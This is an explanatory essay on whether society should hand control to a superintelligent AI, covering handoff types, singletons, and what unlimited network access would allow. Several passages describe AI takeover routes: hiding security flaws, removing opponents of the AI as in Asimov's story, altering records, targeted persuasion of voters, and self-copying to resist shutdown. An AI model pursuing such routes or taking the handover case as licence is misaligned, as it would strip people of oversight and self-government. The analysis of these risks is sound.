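# Would a benevolent superintelligent AI be worth its power over society? How to weigh the benefits against the risks

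## The offer and the terms needed to judge it

AI handover is the transfer of control over society from humans to artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such a transfer could ever be wise, and whether people could reverse it if it went badly. The disagreement is clearest when the transfer is voluntary. Suppose an AI far more capable than any government asks the public for the final say over how society runs, and for access to every computer network, both to read what is there and to act on it. In return, it promises to improve everyone's welfare. Because the public can refuse this offer, someone has to judge whether to accept it.

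In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian version of an October 2026 *New York Times* essay, the columnist Ezra Klein describes a similar bargain. Americans may press a red button that makes China the leading superpower, so far ahead that Americans can barely follow what happens at the frontier of science or geopolitics. In exchange they get riches, new medicines and cheap energy, but they can never take back control. Klein thinks the future that many technologists hope for is a more extreme form of this trade, with AI in China's place. He sets aside the chance that AI kills everyone and asks whether people should want the deal even if the technology works as its investors hope.

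A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field of thought, including strategy and persuasion. A pocket calculator is far better than any accountant at long division but can't do the rest of the accountant's job. A superintelligence would be that much better at the rest of the job too, including tax law and persuading clients. An AI able to make the offer would therefore be better than anyone alive at arguing for it.

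Alignment is the match between the goals an AI pursues and the goals its makers or the public intend it to pursue. A similar mismatch arises when a call centre pays staff for each call they close, hoping customers will get help quickly, and staff soon start hanging up on the difficult ones. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, the physicist Max Tegmark divided the problem into getting machines to understand our goals, adopt them and retain them. An AI could fail at any stage. It might understand what people want but not adopt it as a goal, or adopt the goal and then lose it after rewriting its own code a few times.

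Benevolence means aiming at the good of those affected, but that leaves open whose good and by what standard. A grandmother who gives a child sweets and a mother who locks them away both want the best for the child, but the grandmother is thinking of the child's enjoyment that afternoon and the mother of the child's teeth. The phrase "everyone's welfare" in the offer doesn't settle which standard to use or what to do when one person's welfare conflicts with another's. Benevolence also differs from alignment. An AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's intentions is aligned with the dictator but may be a disaster for everyone else.

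### Oracle, genie, sovereign, singleton

A powerful AI need not rule. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such systems by role, and Katja Grace's reading group notes on the book, *Superintelligence 15*, summarise his scheme. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, pursuing goals that may lie far in the future. Take a country with long hospital waiting lists. An oracle, when asked, would produce a plan for shortening them. A genie, on command, would hire the surgeons and rebuild the schedules, then stop. A sovereign would notice the waiting lists unprompted and deal with them alongside whatever else served its goals.

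These roles differ less than they seem to. Bostrom sees little difference between a genie and a sovereign. A command such as "keep the population healthy" has no natural end, so a genie that obeys it would never stop to wait for another. He also thinks that each type could more or less do the work of the others. For instance, an oracle good enough to answer any question could supply the design for a sovereign. The roles therefore describe how much say humans keep while the AI works, and are a poor guide to what it can do.

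Even a chance to object can give people less say than it appears to. Bostrom suggests that a genie or sovereign might preview its actions, describing what it is about to do so that people can object. Grace points out that a short briefing can't cover everything about the future, so the AI has to choose what to mention. If it has unknowingly misunderstood what people value, it won't know which details would alarm them.

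Accepting the offer means accepting a sovereign. An adviser, meaning an AI that makes recommendations but has no power to carry them out or enforce them, would be closer to an oracle. But the term "sovereign" doesn't specify scale. Grace notes that an AI working unsupervised in an office would qualify, as would an artificial being otherwise like an ordinary human.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. An AI that governed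 one country while rival powers kept their own armies and AIs would not be one. But the offer covers every computer network, and networks cross borders, so an AI that accepted those terms and used them fully would be a singleton or close to one.

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that people hardly noticed it in daily life. Bostrom is attracted to the coordination a singleton allows, since a single highest authority could end arms races that separate states cannot end by themselves. His main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, since no neighbouring state remains to overtake it, intervene or take in emigrants. He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be stable for ever. That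 would be lock-in, a state of affairs that nobody can in practice change any longer. Full rule means that the singleton is an AI with the final say, and no human body can overrule or remove it.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

People could also give up control without voting for full rule. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a timeline of how superintelligence might arrive, distinguishes two ways this could happen. In a trust handoff, people put an AI in a position where it could take over, so their safety depends on its choosing not to. In a decision handoff, they let the AI make the important decisions, either formally or by approving whatever it recommends.

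Both already happen on a small scale. The group gives an example from programming, in which a developer lets Claude, Anthropic's AI, write most of a program. If Claude is skilled enough to hide a security flaw that the developer would miss, the developer has handed off trust. The developer hands off decisions by no longer choosing how to organise the files and by accepting each suggestion unless it looks insane at a glance.

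The large examples come from the *AI 2027* scenario. It has a trust handoff in September 2027, when thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 run inside a fictional company's data centres. Agent-4 is better than any human at coding and at breaking into computers, it helps to run the security of its own network, and the company has asked it to design its successor. It seems loyal, but if it isn't, the company is lost and perhaps the world is too. The scenario has a decision handoff in July 2028, when an AI called Safer-4, built to obey a human oversight committee, negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart and puts it into effect. The committee raises no objection. Whenever members had objected before, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree.

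To show why the two need separate justification, the group uses the example of a nonprofit's board choosing a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, scheme against its members and eventually prove impossible to fire. Others would never do that but would still be bad choices, because they care about different things from the board or take bigger gambles than it would. Honesty and obedience are enough to remove the first danger, but people also need confidence in an AI's goals and judgment to let it decide.

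Suppose a cautious public amends the offer to get the AI's help while keeping control. The AI gets access to every network, but a human committee has to sign each decision before it takes effect. With that access, the AI can alter the systems that run the banks, the power grid and the army's communications, as well as those that carry briefings to the committee and signatures back. It will therefore wait for a signature only if it is disposed to wait. A public that relies on that disposition has made a trust handoff, even if the committee has the legal authority to decide. The signature requirement guards against an honest AI with the wrong priorities, the second kind of candidate in the board's search, but not against a dishonest one.

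Trust handoff is a matter of degree, and by this standard people do it constantly. The employees of any company could ruin it if they all acted together, and the soldiers of any country could unseat its government. But they would have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep it secret, with the law and often their own interests against them. Those obstacles would be much smaller for a single AI present on every network.

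The AI Futures Project leaves open the possibility that people should sometimes hand off trust to AI. The alternatives might be worse, as when an arms race is about to turn into a world war, and rival states that don't trust each other might trust an AI to enforce a treaty. But the project's members expect the people in charge to hand off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits.

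### From Asimov to November 2026

Isaac Asimov described something like the amended offer in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". In it, computers called the Machines run the world economy while a human World Coordinator stays in office. The Coordinator is troubled by small faults in production. A robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, works out that the Machines cause these faults on purpose, to gently remove people who want to get rid of them from positions of influence. The Machines do this because they have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them. The Coordinator finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

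Twenty years later, the question appeared in the popular press as a forecast. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) reported the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's view that machines would match an average person within three to eight years. The forecast was badly wrong, but Minsky's point about control didn't depend on the date. He said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Asked why people couldn't just unplug a troublesome machine, he replied that switching off a system that a country relies on for its economy or defense is like cutting off its food supply.

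Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve possible futures, which readers were invited to vote on online. Two of them resemble the offer. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the first, the benevolent dictator, as a society in which everyone knows that the AI runs things and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. In the second, the protector god also looks after human happiness, but it intervenes so discreetly that people still feel in control of their own lives and many doubt that it exists, so nobody there could be said to have accepted an offer.

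By late 2026, people in the AI industry were arguing publicly over this choice. Matthew Adelstein has made a case for a handover to aligned AI. The essayist Scott Alexander, quoted by Teslo (2026) in *Handing over humanity*, would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo objects that nobody has explained how people could establish that, or what role the consent of most of humanity would play. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that even a kind AI ruler would leave people unfree. It is unclear how many people in the field favour a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared, so the figure is best read as an impression.

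Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, fears that no one will ever make the choice. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views, he imagines a company whose AI does nearly everything better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so competition pushes them to give up control, and the same happens across the economy.

"We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November 2026, in a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wanted technology that gives all humans more agency, and he called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable. He also found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Those positions are consistent only if companies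 refrain from building such an AI or find a way to limit it, and Wang didn't say which. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, as Common Dreams reported, complained that Wang had offered no alternative and no hint that Meta would slow down. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had proposed an alternative in August. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he wants to deliver superintelligence to everyone so that safety comes from a balance of power.

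Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars, arguing that insisting on a human driver is irrational once statistics show that the machine is safer. This is a good argument about driving because accident records exist, but nobody has such a record for governing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." He often welcomes AI that does particular tasks, but he distinguished it from AI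 that governs. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this has long been Amodei's public position, but complains that neither Anthropic nor its rivals have a workable plan for building superintelligence and keeping humans in charge of it. He thinks every alternative to handover is as doomed as handover itself, except not building superintelligence.

Judging the offer first requires knowing what unlimited access would let the AI do, which of the promised benefits need that much power, and whether anyone could check the promise. Even if the promise is sincere, it also matters whether good results would give the AI legitimacy (the right to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule well), what freedom people would lose, and what would happen when the AI made a mistake. The remaining steps are to ask how much a smaller grant of power would achieve and to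 put the answers together.

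## What unlimited network access would let it do

Unlimited network access would give the AI at least five powers on every network: it could read data, change data, operate machines and payments, address people individually, and copy itself onto other computers. A government could instead grant only some of these powers, just as a hospital lets an auditor read its accounts but not move its money.

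### From access to power over a government

An AI that could read private communications would have power over officials even if it never altered anything. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, under eight presidents, and historians often cite his private files on politicians as one reason nobody dismissed him. An AI that had read every message a minister ever sent wouldn't have to make threats, because the minister would know what it had read. It would also learn of any plan to restrict it while the plan was still a draft. If the cabinet tried to bargain with the AI, it would be at a disadvantage, because the AI would have read its notes on how much it was willing to concede.

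An AI that could change data could do more than deceive people. Altering a bank balance and every backup of it in effect moves the money, whereas altering a weather station's readings doesn't change how much rain fell. Land ownership, citizenship and criminal convictions work much like bank balances, because officials act on what the register shows. A government that ordered the AI to stop doing something would also rely on records to find out whether it had stopped.

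Control of machines and payments removes a check that every past ruler has faced, the ability of clerks and soldiers to refuse orders. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) quotes a 1976 remark by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no emperor ever commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops" as a programmer does. Kolt adds that programmers are starting to cede this authority to AI agents. The machines include ordinary ones such as fridges. Pylas (2026), in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, mentions British meat suppliers whose fridges warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, including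 hospitals and water treatment plants. Anyone able to shut off a city's water could use the threat alone to pressure its mayor.

An AI that could address people individually could influence a government through its voters and its staff. A state broadcaster tells everyone the same thing, so listeners can discuss it and opponents can answer it. An AI could write a different letter to each of forty million voters, one about the reader's mortgage and another about a knee operation, and no newspaper could check them all. Every sentence could be true, yet each letter could still leave out the fact that would have changed its reader's mind. The AI could also deceive government staff directly, for example by telephoning a general in the defence minister's voice.

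Copying itself would give the AI a workforce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a large collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, so whoever owns the chips can turn capital directly into labour. The AI's copies could do the work of a civil service, so it would depend less on the existing one. Copying would also make the AI harder to remove. Minsky worried in 1970 that a country would rely on a machine too heavily to unplug it, and if the machine had copied itself, the country might not know where all the copies were.

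### Tax, courts, armies and elections

Of a state's main functions, tax collection probably depends most on networks. Employers report wages and banks move the money electronically, and the government pays its judges and soldiers through the same banking system. An AI that controlled payments could cripple a ministry within weeks by letting its payroll fail.

A judge's decision has an effect only when it reaches other people, usually as a warrant on a police database or an instruction to a bank. Much of the evidence is digital too. Kolt expects AI agents to become subjects, users, producers and enforcers of the law. Under the offer, one system could hold all those roles in the same case. If a citizen sued the AI, it would control the evidence and carry out the judgment.

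An army away from its barracks depends on networks for orders, fuel deliveries and knowing where everyone is, though its soldiers could still fire their rifles without them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a possible AI-enabled cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure, which they class as a route to dominance that would leave an enemy's nuclear deterrent intact. They also describe a possible "fog of war machine" that hides real intentions behind elaborate deceptions. They are concerned about states using such weapons on one another, but an AI with access to its own country's networks could do similar things to that country's army.

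In Britain, for example, voters mark paper ballots and people count them by hand, so an AI would find the count hard to alter. It could reach the electoral register and the campaign much more easily. If it could talk privately to every voter for a year before polling day, it would have little reason to tamper with the count.

### How near present systems come

If the public gave an AI unlimited network access, it wouldn't have to break into anything. Evidence about break-ins still matters to the decision because it helps people judge whether a smaller grant of access would stay small and whether they could take access back from an AI that wanted to keep it.

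The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the hardest of these networks in every completed run, without human help or a way in planted by the designers. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 runs for the newer model and 11 out of 11 for the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. No model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

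The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. The network was small, it had no real users, and the models had one narrow goal. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

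These are good reasons not to use the test to predict whether an AI could break into a network. They are less reassuring about the offer of unlimited access, because an AI that accepted it would also start inside the network with nobody working against it.

In late November 2026 hackers tried to get into the systems of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The department took some services offline as a precaution but, Pylas reported, kept paying pensions and benefits as normal. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reported that some services were still down a week later and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called the attack "AI-enabled". IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that this was not a completed forensic finding. It also reports the NCSC's view that other recent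 AI-assisted attacks exploited old weaknesses, and that AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave attackers no new abilities. The department protected itself by disconnecting, which works only while some important systems remain outside the intruder's reach. Under the offer, the AI could reach all of them.

Disconnecting an AI also depends on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A power station that is supposed to obey only its human managers checks a digital signature to tell their orders from forged ones. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies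 are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

They say the discovery is not an immediate threat to the public. It doesn't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards body, because those rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The US National Security Agency was more alarmed, and CBS News quotes it as calling such discoveries, alongside possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

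This weakens the assumption that a cryptographic scheme is secure because experts have trusted it for years, though it doesn't establish that an AI could forge the signatures of a human oversight committee. The new standards may well hold against today's models, but nobody can test them against a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. If the public relied on cryptography to restrain one, it would come close to giving it power on trust.

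### Where network access runs out

Even with complete access to every network, the AI couldn't reach a paper land register in a locked cabinet or a valve that someone has to turn by hand. Part of Haigh's advice to British organisations was to put more things out of reach, by cutting internet access for services that don't need it and taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor or repair them properly. But the benefits the AI offers would put pressure on organisations to connect more. If it can shorten the queue at every clinic that connects its records, patients at a clinic with a paper diary will soon complain.

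The AI would also lack facts that nobody has recorded. For example, a district nurse may know that one of her patients only pretends to take his pills, but not have written it down. The AI could guess this from pharmacy sales or ask her, but she might not be willing to answer. Other facts don't exist until people settle them, such as whether a village would rather have a bypass or keep its meadow, so the AI couldn't find them by reading everybody's messages.

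Even a superintelligent AI would need time to produce physical things. It might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to make it, and trials would take months to show how well its protection lasted. The AI could hire people and pay them through the banks it controlled, so a shortage of workers wouldn't stop it for long. Early on, though, the workers could refuse, which would give people some leverage that they would lose as robots took over the work.

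Computing power is the limit that outsiders can most easily control. Every working copy of the AI needs chips, and advanced chips sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium in the nuclear era, when states that secured the material could set rules for everyone else. They also think rivals could sabotage a threatening AI project relatively easily, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. For a single country considering the offer, the threat of sabotage is a check on the AI but also a reason to expect an attack. That check would weaken if the AI came to govern the rivals too, or if people's lives came to depend on the same data centres.

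### What total visibility would cost

A shortage of computing power would do little to protect privacy. Suppose each of Britain's roughly 70 million people speaks 16,000 words a day, a common estimate for adults, and their phones pick up all of it. That makes about 1.1 trillion words, or 1.5 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In AISI's test, the newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, a model could process the whole country's conversation for about $3.4 million a day, or less than $20 per person per year. This estimate is rough and leaves out the cost of transcription. By comparison, East Germany's secret police had around 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers for a population of 16 million, and still missed most of what people said.

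Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Surveillance by a benevolent AI is harder to judge. Its defenders could say that privacy protects people from other people, such as a nosy neighbour or a jealous ex-husband. An AI that read everything and never repeated it to a human might even improve privacy in that sense, because it could catch the ex-husband reading his former wife's email. People already let software scan their messages for spam without feeling spied on.

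A spam filter reads messages only to decide where they go, but the AI would use what it read to decide who gets a flat, a research grant or custody of a child. Some people might not mind if it promised to use their messages only for their own good, but most would start to change what they write.

That change would also harm the AI's own work. People who don't know which remarks will count against them can avoid the risk by saying less, usually with no immediate downside. If millions of people did this, the population would seem more contented and conventional to the AI than it really was. A kind AI would want to know if its housing policy was making people miserable, but it would have given them a reason to keep quiet about it. It could promise never to penalise speech, and after some decades of good conduct people might believe it. Until then, anyone who wanted to remove the AI from power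 would have to plan the campaign where the AI could see it.

Total visibility also makes perfect law enforcement possible, and the case for that is serious. Current enforcement is patchy and often unfair, since a shoplifter is easier to catch than a tax evader with a good accountant. An AI that saw every offence could treat both alike. Penalties could also be lighter. If the police catch one speeding driver in fifty, a £100 fine averages £2 per offence, so an AI that caught all fifty could charge each driver £2 for the same average penalty. The AI could also make exceptions. After the November attack, IBTimes UK reported, the Department for Work and Pensions said it wouldn't penalise claimants who missed appointments because its systems were down.

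A deeper objection to perfect enforcement is that societies often learn that a law is bad because people break it. In the 1950s sex between men was a crime in England. When a government committee under John Wolfenden reviewed the law, its witnesses included Patrick Trevor-Roper, an eye surgeon, and Carl Winter, the director of a Cambridge museum. Both were gay, and they could speak as respectable professional men because the police had never caught them. A third witness, the journalist Peter Wildeblood, had already been to prison. In 1957 the committee recommended that private acts between consenting adults be decriminalised, and Parliament changed the law ten years later. With perfect enforcement, every gay witness would either have had a criminal record or never have acted on his feelings, and a sceptical committee could have dismissed him on either ground.

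Enforcement that prevents an offence is worse for reform than enforcement that punishes it, because punishment can prompt protest. In 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested Rosa Parks for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and the arrest set off the boycott that helped to end segregation on the city's buses. An AI that ran the ticketing could have declined to sell Parks a ticket that day, and there would have been no arrest to protest.

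One reply is that a benevolent AI wouldn't need lawbreakers to teach it which laws are bad. It could run trials, grant exemptions and repeal a bad law before anyone suffered under it. Kolt expects AI's superhuman capacity for information and enforcement to both strengthen and undermine institutions built on the rule of law, and hopes that humans and AI agents might reshape the law together. The reply works as long as the AI judges correctly which laws are bad. If it doesn't, people would have lost one of the main ways to show it its mistake and would have to withdraw its powers instead.

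| Power | What it adds | Can people withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Knowledge of officials' secrets, citizens' habits and any plan to restrict the AI | They can stop new reading, but can't make the AI forget what it has learned unless they erase it |
| Changing data | Control over balances, registers and evidence, and over what officials believe has happened | They can stop new changes. To find old ones they need paper or offline copies to compare |
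| Operating machines and payments | The ability to act, or to cut off a ministry or a city, without anyone's obedience | Yes, while manual controls and people who can use them remain. Each year without practice makes it harder |
| Addressing people individually | Influence over voters, officials and soldiers that nobody else can check | They can close official channels, but the AI might use others, and people keep the beliefs they have formed |
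| Copying itself | A workforce as large as the supply of chips allows, and survival if one site shuts down | Probably not. People would have to find every copy, and one that they missed could restore the rest |

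## Which benefits depend on the AI having power

Few of the gains people hope for from a superintelligence require all five of those powers, and some require none. A gain may depend on knowledge alone, on permission to act, or on power to overrule people. Suppose a man has a mole on his back. An AI can recognise skin cancer from a photograph with knowledge alone. To remove the mole with a surgical robot, it needs permission from the man and his hospital. It would need the final say it is asking for only to overrule him and operate after he refuses.

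About 170,000 people die every day, but only some of those deaths should count against refusing to give an AI power, because different deaths have different remedies. Nobody knows how to cure Alzheimer's disease, so an AI could help just by finding a cure and publishing it. Doctors know how to treat malaria, but children still die of it because the drugs don't reach them. An AI could run the deliveries if governments and charities let it. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, or about 19,000 a day, and most smokers already know the danger. To end those deaths quickly, an AI would have to take cigarettes away from about a billion people who want them.

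The other promised gains divide in much the same way.

| Gain | From knowledge alone | With permission to act | By overruling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Diagnoses, designs for drugs | Running trials, clinics and deliveries | Banning tobacco, forcing treatment on people |
| Scientific progress | Proofs, theories, plans for experiments | Operating laboratories | Shutting down dangerous research |
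| Economic growth | Better products, advice to firms | Running factories and building sites | Building over residents' objections |
| Preventing war | Accurate estimates of a rival's forces and aims | Inspecting sites that both sides open | Disarming a state that refuses |
| Preventing pandemics | Spotting outbreaks in public data, designing vaccines | Monitoring laboratories that agree to it | Searching homes, enforcing quarantine |

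### A better diagnosis without a ruler

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that measured a benefit that comes from an AI's knowledge. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents work together like a panel of doctors. The panel starts with only the patient's complaint, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system solved 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, solved 36.1 per cent. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians 46.8 per cent. The system's tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

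The cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, and Microsoft didn't test the system against them. The gap between AI and a good hospital is therefore probably smaller than the gap between the system and the physicians in the study.

Most of the gain came from the underlying general-purpose language model, which could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis, and had no authority over anyone. With only a short prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9 per cent of the hard cases, at an estimated cost of $8,400 each. Adding Microsoft's panel raised accuracy by about four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000 per case. The panel helped a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, much more, raising its accuracy from 46.4 to nearly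 69 per cent.

Microsoft plans to evaluate the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will use it alongside their normal treatment, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. If the AI does as well there, patients could benefit from it while their doctors remain free to disagree with it. Some patients would lose out when a doctor wrongly rejected its advice. An AI with authority could prevent that loss, but the loss is much smaller than the whole gain from better diagnosis.

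Knowledge also takes time to reach people. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but the United States authorised it only in December. Much of the delay came from the trial, which had to run until enough volunteers had caught the virus. Researchers could have shortened it by deliberately infecting volunteers, and thousands of people offered to take part. The researchers lacked permission, which regulators could have granted without giving anyone the final say. Millions of people then refused the vaccine, and only persuasion or force could have changed that.

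Economic growth faces a similar mix of obstacles. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while at 10 per cent it doubles in about seven. A lasting rise in the growth rate might therefore do more for poor people than any single invention. But growth that fast requires new power lines, factories and houses, and people nearby often object to them. If a power line takes two years to build and eight to approve, an AI that ignored objections could save about eight years. It could also miss useful information, such as a farmer's knowledge that the chosen field floods every spring. A fast-growing country could afford to pay many objectors generously, and governments can already force the last few to sell, under court supervision.

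### Treaties and black balls

Advice helps less against war and pandemics, because the governments that would have to follow it often gain by ignoring it. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites research by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties have often fallen short of their aims except in trade and finance. They identified enforcement as the main thing negotiators could change to make treaties work better.

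Trade is different because each country has something to lose. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against one another. A government that imprisons its own journalists takes nothing comparable from its neighbours, so they have less reason to act. Disarmament treaties rely on independent inspectors. Pandemic preparations have involved little exchange of concessions or independent inspection. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most earlier monitoring was voluntary or relied on governments reporting on themselves. In past emergencies, some states refused to share data, drugs or vaccines.

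An AI that governed every signatory could solve this problem. An AI that only inspected might also solve it, if states agreed in advance what would happen to any state that cheated. The inspector would remove one reason for refusing to sign, the fear that others would cheat undetected. It couldn't help with a state that refused because it wanted the weapons.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom explains why the world might need something stronger. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where no ball can be put back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to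 make, and he thinks people were lucky that it does.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, and no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means at least as much harm as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

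Different black balls require different powers. Some would cause an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American physicists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. A sufficiently knowledgeable adviser could have corrected the calculation. But if anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, someone would have to stop each bomber in time. If a state could safely win a nuclear war by striking first, someone would have to restrain states. During the Cold War, the superpowers could have reduced the danger and saved more than $10 trillion by scrapping most of their warheads, but decades of negotiation achieved only limited cuts.

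To prevent such attacks by persuasion instead, an AI would have to persuade almost everyone willing to carry them out. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might reduce the risk from such a technology by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so he treats each order of magnitude (factor of ten) as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about a tenth, and across six, by about a twentieth.

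Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to counter this kind of threat. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and human officers can send a drone or the police. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that better surveillance could expose coup plotters as well as bioterrorists. Bostrom accepts that such a system could also entrench a despot or a bad world government, which was his worry about a singleton.

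Even if the hypothesis is true, it justifies much less power than the offer would give the AI. Bostrom's argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to settle disputes between states that could otherwise end in devastation. It gives no reason for an AI to control schools or pensions. It also doesn't require an AI ruler, since humans could run the system. Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent parties must agree before it operates. He would start with smaller steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But he warns that such steps cover only some of the dangers.

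The better argument for granting power early is that a worldwide system would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the first attack. If the public waited for proof, it could be too late. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way and worries about relying too much on governance. The case for granting an AI even this limited power depends on how likely a black ball is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

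### Adelstein's case for handing over decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that AIs could exceed humans in virtue, competence and speed. He would therefore hand them most high-stakes decisions once they were aligned, coherent and well tested, even if no future technology would destroy civilization by default.

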